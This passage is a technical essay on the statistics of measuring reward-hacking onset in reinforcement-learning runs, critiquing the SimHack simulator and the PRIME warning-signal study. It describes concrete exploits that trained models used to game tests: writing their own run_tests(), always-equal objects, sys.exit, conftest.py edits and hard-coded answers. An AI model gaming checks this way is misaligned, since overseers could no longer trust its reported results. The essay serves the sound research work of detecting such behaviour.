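The largest coverage test so far points to a much higher minimum number of runs than the Atari study did. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic environments, about 334,000 times for each algorithm-environment pair. They treated those runs as the ground truth and drew 1,000 data sets from them at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair. When they weighted all the environments equally, percentile bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often with small samples. They give the minimum as 100 runs per pair in the text, but as 50 for equal weighting in the caption to the relevant graph.

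This doesn't flatly contradict the finding that ten runs are enough, because Jordan and colleagues used a stricter test. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, so they gave each of the 112 pairings a tiny share of the permitted 5% error. This correction pushes the ends of each interval into the extreme tails of the resampled scores, and ten runs give very little information about those tails. They also averaged scores instead of using the interquartile mean, so that bad runs would count. Estimating one interval for one algorithm is an easier problem, but ranking several algorithms or warning signals is closer to the one they studied.

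With another weighting, designed to prevent any algorithm from winning merely through a favourable choice of environments, ten runs gave adequate coverage, but the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. An interval can achieve good coverage by being too wide to be useful, so a coverage figure should always be reported with the interval's width.

Statisticians have also tested the bootstrap on small samples from a single source, like those in a precursor study. Owen simulated samples of 2 to 20 values and calls the percentile method "not competitive" with the bootstrap t, which rescales each resample by its own spread. For ten values from an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, the BCa interval had 87.7% coverage and Student's t had 90.0%. The large-sample formulas that Owen quotes imply that, on such data, the plain percentile interval falls short of its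 intended coverage by over a third more than BCa does (own calculation). In the Atari result, by contrast, the percentile method beat BCa, plausibly because pooling had removed most of the skew that BCa tries to correct.

Owen also recounts a 2023 study in which L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested several interval methods on 2,400 numerical integration problems. A method failed a problem if fewer than 927 of its 1,000 intervals contained the right answer. The percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 problems, and Student's t failed three. The estimates had nearly symmetric distributions with heavy tails, which suits Student's t unusually well, so the size of the gap won't carry over to reinforcement learning. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) reports the same weakness in its simulations. Coverage was well below 95% at 10 and 20 observations, and the percentile method did worst on skewed data.

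### One environment, one lead per run

A study of a precursor signal usually trains models in one environment and gets one lead from each run that goes on to hack. This makes it similar to the single Atari game and PuddleWorld cases, so the advice that ten runs are enough doesn't apply. With five runs, coverage is about 85% in the table above, even for well-behaved leads. Stratifying doesn't make up for having so few runs, because there is only one stratum.

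Several thresholds or signals measured in the same five runs can't be pooled as if they were separate tasks, because one odd run affects all of them. Pooling the outputs sampled within a run doesn't help either. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar mistake in tests of agents that operate phone apps. Resampling only the individual attempts, while ignoring differences between the tasks, makes intervals much too narrow. They instead resample at each level in turn, starting with the tasks. The equivalent for training runs is to resample the runs first. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares two ways of training language-model agents, does this with three seeds and acknowledges that the coverage of its intervals is only approximate.

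A team that trained three runs in each of ten environments could compute a reasonable stratified interval for the signal's average lead over those ten. The lead in any one environment could differ from that average, and a signal that always came late in one environment could still have a good average lead. The interval would also provide little information about the lead in an eleventh environment. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, to see how far results might carry over to other games, their intervals became much wider.

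The PuddleWorld problem also applies to leads. Suppose a signal normally fires 40 steps before hacking begins, but in 5% of runs it fires long afterwards. A sample of five runs will include no late runs 77% of the time (own calculation), and the bootstrap interval will then exclude the late runs completely.

The bootstrap is even less useful for lead reliability. If the signal came first in all five runs, it will also come first in every run of every resample, so the interval will run from 100% to 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) faces the same problem because all 50 of its seeds reached a certain stage of a task. It uses the percentile bootstrap for average scores, but it estimates the probability that a new seed will succeed with a Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. That interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

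The justification for the interquartile mean also doesn't apply when there is only one environment. Patterson and colleagues point out that it was meant for collections of tasks, where it keeps trivial and impossible games from distorting the summary. Within one task, it discards the runs that reveal a failure. They saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode.

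*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the interquartile mean in this way. It trains each method with nine seeds in each of four environments, then drops the two best and two worst seeds in each environment and averages the other five. Nine seeds is an improvement on the three it began with, but a method that ended in severe reward hacking in two of the nine runs could still look safe in that average. For the five invented leads, the interquartile mean drops the 9 and the 90 and gives about 40 steps, which leaves out the run with the least warning.

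## Onset times in 325 reward-hacking runs

There is little published evidence on how much onset varies between runs of the same recipe. The largest collection of runs comes from Deng and colleagues, who built it to test SimHack, a simulator that predicts onset before training starts. The collection contains 325 runs of 33 recipes, about ten per recipe, and took roughly 9,000 A100 GPU-hours.

Each run trained a Qwen3 language model with either 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. In 305 of the runs, the model could cheat by writing its own `run_tests()`, as described earlier. In the other 20, the prompt contained a few example tests and an instruction to write the most minimalist code, and the scoring program accepted any code that passed those tests. One output for a grid-colouring problem stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for any other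 grid.

The researchers count an attempt to rig the tests as a hack even when it fails or when the solution would have passed anyway. Their hack rate therefore includes somewhat more than the outputs that earn undeserved reward, so it can reach one half before the share of those outputs does.

In the `run_tests()` environment, a run of the 4B model took about 49 GPU-hours on average, and a run of the 0.6B model took about 13. Five runs of the larger model use about 245 GPU-hours, which might lead a study to stop at five.

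### Does the initial hack rate fix the onset?

A model that already hacks occasionally might reach onset sooner than one that almost never does. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning, supports this idea with a planted hack. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word, without telling it about the reward. They trained the model separately for each of six words, for 100 steps each time, and recorded when half of the stories contained the word.

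| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate shortens the delay by three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The ordering is clear, but there is little evidence for the shape of the curve. "Whisper" started above 50%, so its delay of zero is automatic, and only two other words started above 1%. Below 1%, the table mostly suggests a steeper relationship. The starting rate falls by less than two halvings between "midnight" and "ocean", but the delay grows by 26 steps, or about 15 per halving (own calculation). The three lowest rates also match one, two and three occurrences in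 640 stories. If they do come from counts that small, even the order of the three words is uncertain.

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hack rate could take substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Onset also varied widely for a single starting model when they changed the learning rate (which scales each weight update), the order of the prompts, or the number of outputs per prompt. These results are consistent with the forest stories, where the recipe stayed fixed and the starting rate varied 500-fold. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the planted word took 38 to 77 steps to reach 50%, depending only on how the researchers scored the visible part of the task.

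*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) identifies one reason why the starting rate is an incomplete guide. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept empty phrases like "Thought process:" as correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce 14 of these patterns at different rates. They then multiplied each pattern's rate by the share of times the judge accepted it to get its "exposure", the expected number of rewarded hacks per step.

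They defined onset as a lasting rise of at least five percentage points in successful hacks. Over 14 onsets, the rank correlation between the onset step and exposure was −0.84, compared with −0.51 for the starting rate alone. (A correlation of −1 would mean that higher values always came with earlier onsets.)

In their data, onset was almost inversely proportional to exposure. By that rule, "forgotten", which started out five times as common as "midnight", should have taken over in three or four steps (own calculation), but it took 11. The two set-ups differ in learning rate and in the definition of onset, among other things, so there is no reason to expect one curve to fit both. The rule is also imprecise within its own set-up. For one run, it predicted onset at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and the actual onset was at step 60.

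### Five runs against five others

To judge their simulator, Deng and colleagues measured how well real runs predict other real runs. For each of eight recipes for the 4B model, they randomly split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median onset of the other. They expressed the error as a percentage of the second group's median, then averaged the errors over 100 random splits. Averaging makes the result depend less on any particular split, but each recipe's figure still comes from ten runs.

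On average, the median onset time of five runs differed from the median of five other runs of the same recipe by 23.5%. For one recipe, the average difference was 44.5%. The last column of the table shows the spread of single runs, estimated from these differences.

| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Error of simulator | Standard deviation of single-run onsets, as a share of the median (own estimate) |
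|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | not measurable |
| Random prompt order 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% | 28% |
| Random prompt order 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% | 46% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 27.4% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 44.5% | 18.1% | 74% |
| Easy prompts first | 8.8% | 9.5% | 15% |
| 32 outputs per prompt | 40.3% | 19.3% | 67% |
| 64 outputs per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% | 37% |
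| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% | 39% |

The estimate assumes that onsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, measured as a fraction of the median. The median of five onsets has a standard error of 0.536σ. The difference between two independent medians of five has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.757σ. The average absolute value of a normally distributed difference with mean zero is 0.80 standard errors, so the average gap between the medians of two groups of five should be about 0.604σ. Setting this equal to 0.235 gives σ ≈ 0.39.

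Excluding the low-learning-rate recipe, which shows no spread for a reason explained below, raises the estimate to 44%. The errors are percentages of a median that is itself noisy, which inflates them by roughly 9%, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 41% (own calculations). A single run's onset therefore varies by about 40% of the median. If the typical onset is at step 100, it would not be unusual for one run to have its onset at step 60 and another at step 140.

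We can now work out how many runs would fix the median onset to within 10%. For larger samples the standard error of a median is about 1.253σ/√*n*, so a 95% margin of 10% requires

1.96 × 1.253 × 0.40 / √*n* = 0.10,

which gives *n* ≈ 97. For the 4B model that comes to about 4,750 GPU-hours, more than half the cost of the entire data set, to measure one number for one recipe. With five runs the margin is about 42% either way (own calculations).

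The figure of 97 runs is an average over recipes that probably differ a lot. At a spread of 15%, as with easy prompts first, 13 runs would be enough, while a spread of 74% would require about 330 (own calculations). The 330 should not be taken literally, because a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 74% of its median would put about 9% of onsets before step zero. The onsets for that recipe must therefore be distributed differently, perhaps with a few runs far later than the rest. Ten runs per recipe are also too few to say with confidence which recipes have the most consistent onset times.

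Onsets may vary less in other set-ups. Lyu and colleagues ran three of their configurations with two seeds each, and the onsets were at steps 60 and 50, 40 and 40, and 60 and 50. These pairs imply a spread of about 10%, but with only three pairs the 95% interval extends to 39% (own calculations). The researchers also checked for onset only every ten steps. The spread may be smaller because the winning patterns in those runs started with three to five expected rewarded hacks per step, so the onset didn't depend on when the model first produced one by chance.

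With a spread of 40%, two runs of the same recipe would differ by about 45% of the median on average (own calculation). Prime Intellect reports that telling a model not to write about metals made it adopt the rewarded word "silver" sooner, but the gap between the two single runs, step 41 against step 64, is roughly that size. A larger model showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 53 steps against 66. The instruction may really speed up adoption, but four runs are too few to establish this. More runs would be cheap, since Prime Intellect puts the cost of reproducing reward hacking at this scale at under a dollar.

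### Does the simulator beat five real runs?

SimHack tracks the probability that the model will answer each training prompt correctly, with a hack, or in some other way. At each simulated step, it samples outputs from these probabilities and compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated the strength of these effects from ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with one recipe. They then simulated each of the eight 4B recipes 100 times, using only outputs sampled from the 4B model before training. The ten 0.6B runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and the simulations took almost no compute.

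The simulator's predicted median missed the median of the real runs by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of five real runs. Deng and colleagues conclude that the simulator outperforms five real runs. It does on this test, but the test puts the real runs at a much greater disadvantage than it appears to.

If ten onset times have a mean of 100 steps and five of them average 90, the other five must average 110. The two halves are 20 steps apart, but each is only 10 steps from the overall mean. The same ratio holds for every equal split, so always predicting 100 gives exactly half the error of using one half's average to predict the other's. Predictions from the real runs have a larger error because both averages are noisy, and because when one half averages above the overall mean, the other must average below it.

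The halving is only approximate for medians. If onsets were normally distributed, the median of all ten runs would have about 56% of the baseline's error (own calculation). The simulator's error of 11.3% is 48% of the baseline's 23.5%, so it did about as well as a predictor that always guesses the centre of the ten runs.

That is a good result, since the simulator had not seen those runs. But it doesn't mean that five real runs are twice as far from the recipe's true median as the simulator is. Even a prediction equal to the true median would miss the median of five held-out runs by about 16.6% on average if onsets were normally distributed (own calculation). The simulator scored better than that, which no method could be expected to do on normal data, so some of its advantage must come from luck, the shape of the onset distributions, or the scoring.

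The results for individual recipes support the same conclusion. For any prediction, the distances to the two halves' medians add up to at least the gap between those medians. The prediction's error in steps, averaged over both halves, therefore can't be less than half the baseline's. Yet the simulator's error is less than half the baseline's on five of the seven recipes that show any spread, and it is 29% of the baseline's on the recipe that puts hack-prone prompts first.

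Dividing each error by the held-out median relaxes this limit somewhat, because it favours low predictions. But to reach 29% this way, the disagreement between halves would have to come mainly from splits in which one half's median was about 2.5 times the other's (own calculation). A few very late runs could produce such splits. A figure this low would also be easy to reach if the simulator's predictions had been compared with all ten runs at once, but Deng and colleagues state that they averaged every metric across the splits.

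The simulator has almost no advantage over five real runs in predicting early onsets. For the 20th percentile, the cautious figure for planning, Deng and colleagues used a score that penalises a prediction four times as heavily for being too late as for being too early. The simulator's error was 7.9% and that of the five real runs was 8.3%. The simulator did better on four recipes and worse on three. A predictor at the centre of the ten runs should again have had about half the baseline's error, so the simulator's 20th percentiles must have been noticeably off.

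The simulator did better at ranking recipes from early to late onset. Its ranking correlated at 0.85 with the held-out runs, compared with 0.67 for the other five real runs. If two equally noisy measurements correlate at 0.67, the true values should correlate with either at about √0.67, or 0.82 (own calculation). The simulator's ranking was therefore about as accurate as this test could measure. It also used less compute than three real runs of the 4B model, not counting the outputs sampled before training.

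### Runs that never reached onset

Both methods have zero error on the low-learning-rate recipe, which used a learning rate less than half that of the others. Ten runs are very unlikely to have exactly the same onset time unless all of them were censored, meaning they ended before reward hacking began. In that case, the last step would be recorded as the onset of each run.

The published error for the median is zero, so at least eight of the ten runs must share one recorded onset step. If three runs had reached onset early, about one split in six would have put all three in the same half and changed its median, and the error over 100 splits would not have been zero. The error for the 20th percentile is also zero. With five runs per half, that percentile normally depends on the earliest run, so very probably all ten share that step (own calculations). It is almost certainly the last one.

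The simulator correctly predicted that hacking would not take over within the training period. But this recipe provides no information about timing, and including it lowers both average errors. Over the other seven recipes, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs (own calculations).

Censoring may have affected the other recipes too. The 4B runs in the `run_tests()` environment averaged 193 steps, so a run that would have reached onset at step 300 was probably recorded at around step 200. The median is a sensible choice because it stays correct as long as fewer than half the runs are censored, whereas the mean comes out too low as soon as one is. Recording late runs at their last step still reduces the measured spread, so the estimate of 40% may be too low. Statistical methods for censored data avoid this by treating the last step only as a lower limit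 on the onset time.

Some runs might never hack, however long they continued. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking in code generation, lists the outcomes of ten seeds in one configuration. Seven hacked, with pass rates of at least 90% on the visible tests and under 2% on the full set. Two collapsed and passed nothing, and one stayed honest but passed very little. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of runs that end up hacking is 40% to 89% (own calculation). Recording a collapsed run's last step as its onset time treats it as a late hacker, when the model may no longer be able to hack.

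Lyu and colleagues also had a mix of runs that reached onset and runs that did not. Within 300 steps, 12 of their 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns reached onset, and none of their runs on easy problems did. A study that plans for five leads may therefore need considerably more than five runs.

### The missing effect of prompt order

In the SimHack data, prompt order is part of the recipe. The two random orders in the table therefore count as separate recipes, and the 40% spread does not include any difference between shuffles.

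Deliberately changing the prompt order can have a large effect on onset time. Deng and colleagues trained with four prompt orders that the simulator predicted would delay hacking. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four comparison orders. One comparison order put the most hack-prone prompts first, which probably made the gap larger than it would be against random orders alone. But even if each order had been run only once, a gap this size would be about two standard errors (own calculation, using a 40% spread), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

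Random shuffles should differ from one another less than orders designed to delay hacking, but two orders are too few to estimate how much less. If shuffling contributed as much variance as everything else combined, the spread would rise from 40% to 57%, and the number of runs needed to estimate the median to within 10% would double to about 190 (own calculations).

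## A forty-step lead read from averaged curves: the PRIME study

If onset varies between runs by about 40% of its median, a warning signal can reliably come first only if its timing shifts with the onset from run to run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports that its PRIME score rises about 40 steps before a coding model starts to hack its reward regularly. That figure comes from curves averaged over runs, which can't show in how many runs the signal came first.

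### What the study measured

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming-contest problems. The reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test harness with three known weaknesses. A submission could exploit these by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, calling `sys.exit` to stop the program early, or adding a `conftest.py` file that changes how the tests run. A second, complete harness gave a "gold" score that was not used in training. An output counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the first harness and below 0.1 on the second.

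To compute the PRIME score, Beigi and colleagues show the model a fixed set of hacks. For each one, they ask whether the solution solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there is a concrete mechanism by which it could pass such a test and still fail the task. They call the three abilities correctness self-assessment, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning. Two other language models grade each answer from 0 to 5, and the PRIME score is the share of hacks on which all three answers get at least 4.

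The third question itself suggests that the solution might be a hack, so the score measures what the model can explain when prompted. The grading seems dependable, since the two graders agreed on 94% of audited answers and human annotators agreed with them on 92%. But these agreement rates don't measure how much the score varies between training runs.

The three components crossed a threshold of 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The combined score crossed 0.35 near step 124. Beigi and colleagues define sustained onset as the first checkpoint at which the hack rate is at least 25% for two successive evaluations. This came near step 164, which gives the combined score a lead of about 40 steps.

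The forty-step lead is measured to the point where hacking became frequent, not to the first hack. In an example that Beigi and colleagues trace through training, the model was already submitting an object that compares equal to everything at step 40. The gold pass rate also peaked near step 100 and then fell from 0.49 to 0.12, so the damage had probably begun before the PRIME score crossed its threshold.

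### How many runs?

Beigi and colleagues don't state the number of runs or seeds behind any of their results, in the main text or the appendix.

| Result | What they state about the sample |
|---|---|
| Order of the three components | No number of runs |
| Lead of about 40 steps | "Run-averaged trajectories", no number of runs |
| Forecast of later hacking | 200 checkpoints from before onset, no number of runs |
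| Changes of reward during training | All branches start from one checkpoint near step 180, no number of repeats |
| Comparison of model sizes and families | Final scores for each model, no number of runs per model |
| Removal of PRIME from the activations | No number of runs or checkpoints |

"Run-averaged" implies at least two runs, and the 200 checkpoints allow a rough guess at the number. A run with its onset at step 164 has about 16 earlier checkpoints if they are ten steps apart, and about 33 if they are five steps apart. The 200 checkpoints would then come from about 12 or 6 runs, respectively (own calculation). But Beigi and colleagues don't give the evaluation interval either, and some of the checkpoints may belong to other models in the study.

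The crossing steps they report do not fit a regular evaluation interval, so they either evaluated the model at nearly every step or interpolated between evaluations. An error of a few steps hardly matters for a 40-step gap, but it matters more for their claim that the model's internal activations reveal each component four to seven steps before its answers do. They also derived the activation measure from a checkpoint at step 200, which would not yet exist at step 96 of a first run.

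### The same average from different runs

Suppose that in five invented runs the signal fires at steps 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180, and reward hacking begins at steps 140, 160, 180, 200 and 220. The table shows two ways to pair the signal steps with the onset steps.

| Signal | Onset, first pairing | Lead | Onset, reversed pairing | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 40 | 220 | 120 |
| 120 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80 |
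| 140 | 180 | 40 | 180 | 40 |
| 160 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| 180 | 220 | 40 | 140 | −40 |

If the signal and the hack rate each jump from 0 to 1 in every run, each averaged curve rises by a fifth each time a run jumps. Both pairings therefore produce the same two curves, 40 steps apart at every height, and the same average lead of 40 steps. With the first pairing, the signal comes first in every run. With the reversed pairing, it comes first in only three runs, and in one run it comes 40 steps after the hack.

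The averaged curves can show a long lead even when the signal is late in most runs. Suppose the signals in five runs fire at steps 100, 110, 200, 210 and 220, and the onsets in the same runs come at steps 230, 240, 190, 200 and 210. In the last three runs, the signal fires ten steps after the onset. But two of the five signals have fired by step 110, and the second-earliest onset doesn't come until step 200, so the curves show a lead of 90 steps at a height of 40%.

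Steps 124 and 164 could have a similar explanation. If the PRIME score jumped from its baseline of about 0.15 to its final 0.77 in each run, the averaged score would reach 0.35 when about a third of the runs had jumped. If the hack rate jumped from 0 to its final 0.65, the average would reach 0.25 when 38% had jumped (own calculations). The lead would then be the gap between the earlier signals and the earlier onsets, which could come from different runs.

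Real runs may change more gradually than this, and an averaged curve can't show whether they do. Psychologists have objected to averaged learning curves since the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual learning curves could produce the same mean curve. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, the average curves for two tasks were nearly identical, although people solved one task suddenly and learned the other gradually.

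One remedy in that field is the backward learning curve, which lines up individuals by the moment each one solved the task. Researchers could similarly line up each training run by its own onset and average the signal over the steps before it. This would show whether the signal usually rises before onset.

Self-assessment, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning may likewise develop in that order in every run, or only in the average. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models that train on their own answers, gives a small example of how an average can misdescribe its runs. When the model chose its training answers by majority vote, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds. The average change is almost exactly zero (own calculation), although accuracy moved by at least one point in every run. The study reports the spread across seeds instead of a pooled p-value.

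### The variance of a lead

What averaging removes is the covariance between signal and onset, a measure of how far they shift together from run to run. For a lead *L* = *O* − *S*, where *O* is the onset step and *S* the signal step in the same run,

Var(*L*) = Var(*O*) + Var(*S*) − 2 Cov(*O*, *S*).

In the invented runs, the steps at which the signal and the onset occur each have a variance of 1,000. The first pairing gives them a covariance of +1,000, so the variance of the lead is zero. The reversed pairing gives a covariance of −1,000, so the variance of the lead is 4,000 and its standard deviation is 63 steps (own calculations). Computing the lead within each run accounts for the covariance.

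To gauge how much this matters for PRIME, we can apply the 40% spread estimated from the runs of Deng and colleagues. With a typical onset at step 164, the standard deviation would be about 66 steps. The table assumes that the timing of the signal has the same standard deviation, that both times are normally distributed, and that the average lead is 40 steps (own calculations).

| Correlation between signal and onset | Standard deviation of the lead | Runs in which the signal comes first |
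|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 steps | 67% |
| 0.5 | 66 steps | 73% |
| 0.8 | 41 steps | 83% |
| 0.9 | 29 steps | 91% |
| 0.95 | 21 steps | 97% |

The correlation would have to be about 0.9 for the signal to come first in nine runs out of ten. Such a correlation isn't implausible, since a late first hack could delay both events. But the onsets may vary much less. With a spread of 10%, as in the few repeated runs by Lyu and colleagues, the signal would come first in about 96% of runs even if its timing were unrelated to the onset (own calculation). The published 40-step lead is compatible with all of these cases.

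The same formula explains why researchers often compare two methods on shared seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained government policies in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. Across three training objectives, the two versions' results had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. With one objective, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Analyzing the same 44 runs without pairing gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018. Sharma notes that a negative correlation would make pairing worse than independent runs.

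Researchers comparing two methods can choose whether to pair their runs, but a lead exists only within a single run. If signal and onset times were negatively correlated, the lead would vary more from run to run, and no other pairing could remove that extra variance because the signal would be unreliable.

Pairing doesn't compensate for having very few runs. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) tested small improvements in image and text classifiers with three paired seeds. The test flips the sign of each difference at random and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are always at least as extreme as the data, so the exact two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. For one text classifier, an unpaired t-test gave 0.003 and the paired test gave 0.24, which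 is slightly below 0.25 because Du estimates the p-value from randomly drawn sign flips. With the same paired test, three positive leads in three runs couldn't give an exact two-sided p-value below 0.25 either.

### The threshold of 0.35

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold "descriptive", which suggests that they chose it after seeing the curves. They add that the signal still precedes onset at nearby thresholds. In their forecasting results, onset came within about 20 steps after a score of 0.55, within about 40 steps after 0.35, and more than 60 steps after 0.15. So the signal comes first over a wide range of thresholds, at least on average.

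The length of the lead is less certain. By those figures, moving the threshold by 0.05 changes the lead by about five steps (own calculation). Raising the onset threshold would lengthen it. Beigi and colleagues used a checkpoint near step 180 for later experiments, and its hack rate was about 40%, so the lead would probably be more than 56 steps with Deng and colleagues' threshold of 50%.

The PRIME study's definitions could also favour the signal if applied to individual runs. Onset requires two successive high readings, while the signal apparently needs only one, so a chance spike could trigger the signal but not count as onset.

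*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. The researchers set 12 pairs of thresholds in advance, each with one for the gap between the training score and a clean score and one for shortcut behaviour in high-scoring outputs. In each run, they found the first step at which both smoothed measures met each pair of thresholds, and took the most frequent step as the onset. Five authors then audited the results blind. This procedure defines only the onset, but researchers could fix a signal's threshold in the same way. Applying a range of thresholds to each run would show whether the signal precedes the onset in individual runs as well as on average.

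### What 200 checkpoints are worth

A rising PRIME score could forecast hacking merely because both rise during training. To test whether the score improves predictions based on the current hack rate, Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 pre-onset checkpoints by PRIME score and hack rate, then averaged each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

| PRIME score now | Hack rate now under 5% | In between | Hack rate now 15–30% |
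|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

The later hack rate rises with the PRIME score in every column. Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked often but had a low score. But the groups don't hold the training step constant, so step count alone might explain some of this pattern.

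Successive checkpoints of one run share nearly all of their history, so the 200 checkpoints carry less information than 200 separate runs would. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, discusses the error of treating dependent observations, including measurements correlated in time, as independent. In one issue of a leading journal, he found this error in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little information to be certain. Beigi and colleagues attach no p-value or interval to the table, so they don't formally make the error, but a reader could easily mistake 200 for the sample size.

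A standard formula gives the approximate loss. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and any two in the same group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent observations when estimating an average. The denominator is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains for trials that assign whole classes of students to a treatment. Ten runs with 20 checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 checkpoints are worth about 19. The table shows other ways to arrive at 200 (own calculations).

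| Runs × checkpoints per run | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 × 40 | 23 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 × 20 | 42 | 19 | 11 |
| 25 × 8 | 83 | 44 | 27 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the effective number approaches the number of runs. Saving checkpoints more often wouldn't help much either, because with a correlation of 0.5, a run never counts as more than two independent checkpoints, however many it has (own calculation).

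The formula is only a rough guide here, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than distant ones, and a comparison between two groups loses less information if the same runs contribute to both. It could also overstate the information in the most striking group, the quiet checkpoints with high scores. The 200 checkpoints are split among nine groups, an average of about 22 each, so a single run that stayed quiet for a long time with a high score could supply most of that group.

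### Resampling whole runs

The cluster bootstrap accounts for this dependence. *ClusterBootstrap* (Deen and de Rooij, 2019) describes it for repeated measurements of the same people. Each resample draws people with replacement and keeps all of each person's measurements. For ten training runs, we would redraw whole runs with all their checkpoints and recompute the table of later hack rates each time. The spread of each entry across resamples would then reflect differences between runs.

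This would also reveal whether a group depends on a single run. With ten runs, any particular run is missing from about 35% of resamples (own calculation). If one run supplied all the quiet checkpoints with high scores, that group would be empty in those resamples.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, this method understates the variation between runs when there are few of them. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials with 6, 12 or 24 clusters per arm and skewed costs. Average coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 86.4% to 93.8% for two versions of the cluster bootstrap, and from 93.5% to 94.8% for a formula that adjusts the standard error for clustering. At worst, the simpler bootstrap's intervals missed the true value 14% of the time with six clusters per arm and 10% with twelve. Flynn and Peters suggest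 considering the cluster bootstrap only when there are at least about 24 clusters per arm.

The evidence isn't unanimous. Deen and de Rooij cite a study in support of using the cluster bootstrap over two common alternatives when there are ten or fewer clusters and the alternatives' assumptions are in doubt. The wild cluster bootstrap is also popular when there are few clusters, but *Randomization Inference* (2024) warns that it appears to need rather restrictive conditions on how similar the clusters are.

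None of these methods is necessary for analysing the lead itself. McNabb and Murayama, in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, argue that reducing each cluster to a single summary number often works as well as a more complex model. Here each run is a cluster, and its lead is the summary number. A paper could list the leads in one line, and readers could then see how many there were and how many were negative.

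### Evidence that more seeds would not supply

Repeating the same recipe a hundred times would measure the lead very precisely, but that alone wouldn't show that the PRIME score adds information beyond the hack rate. The comparison at equal current hack rates tests this directly, even if its sample is smaller than it looks. This matters because elaborate measures can turn out to be redundant. In an informal test on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that probes of the activations detected hacks almost perfectly, but that simple checks of the output did just as well. That test was about detecting hacks, not forecasting them as in the PRIME table.

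Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward partway through training, by copying a checkpoint from about step 180 and continuing it under different rewards without telling the model. When a branch's new reward fixed two of the three weaknesses, hacking shifted to the third, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks in that branch. The model got better at explaining the remaining exploit 12, 15 and 17 steps before it used that exploit more. If they trained each branch once, these are the study's only leads from individual runs, and all three are positive. But the branches share their first 180 or so steps and start from a model that already hacks.

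Under the gold reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. After 80 steps of gold training, the researchers restored the flawed reward, and the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, down from 164 the first time. Feng and colleagues found that continuations of one checkpoint can produce very different results, so repeating these branches would be useful. Still, changes this large and fast are hard to attribute to chance.

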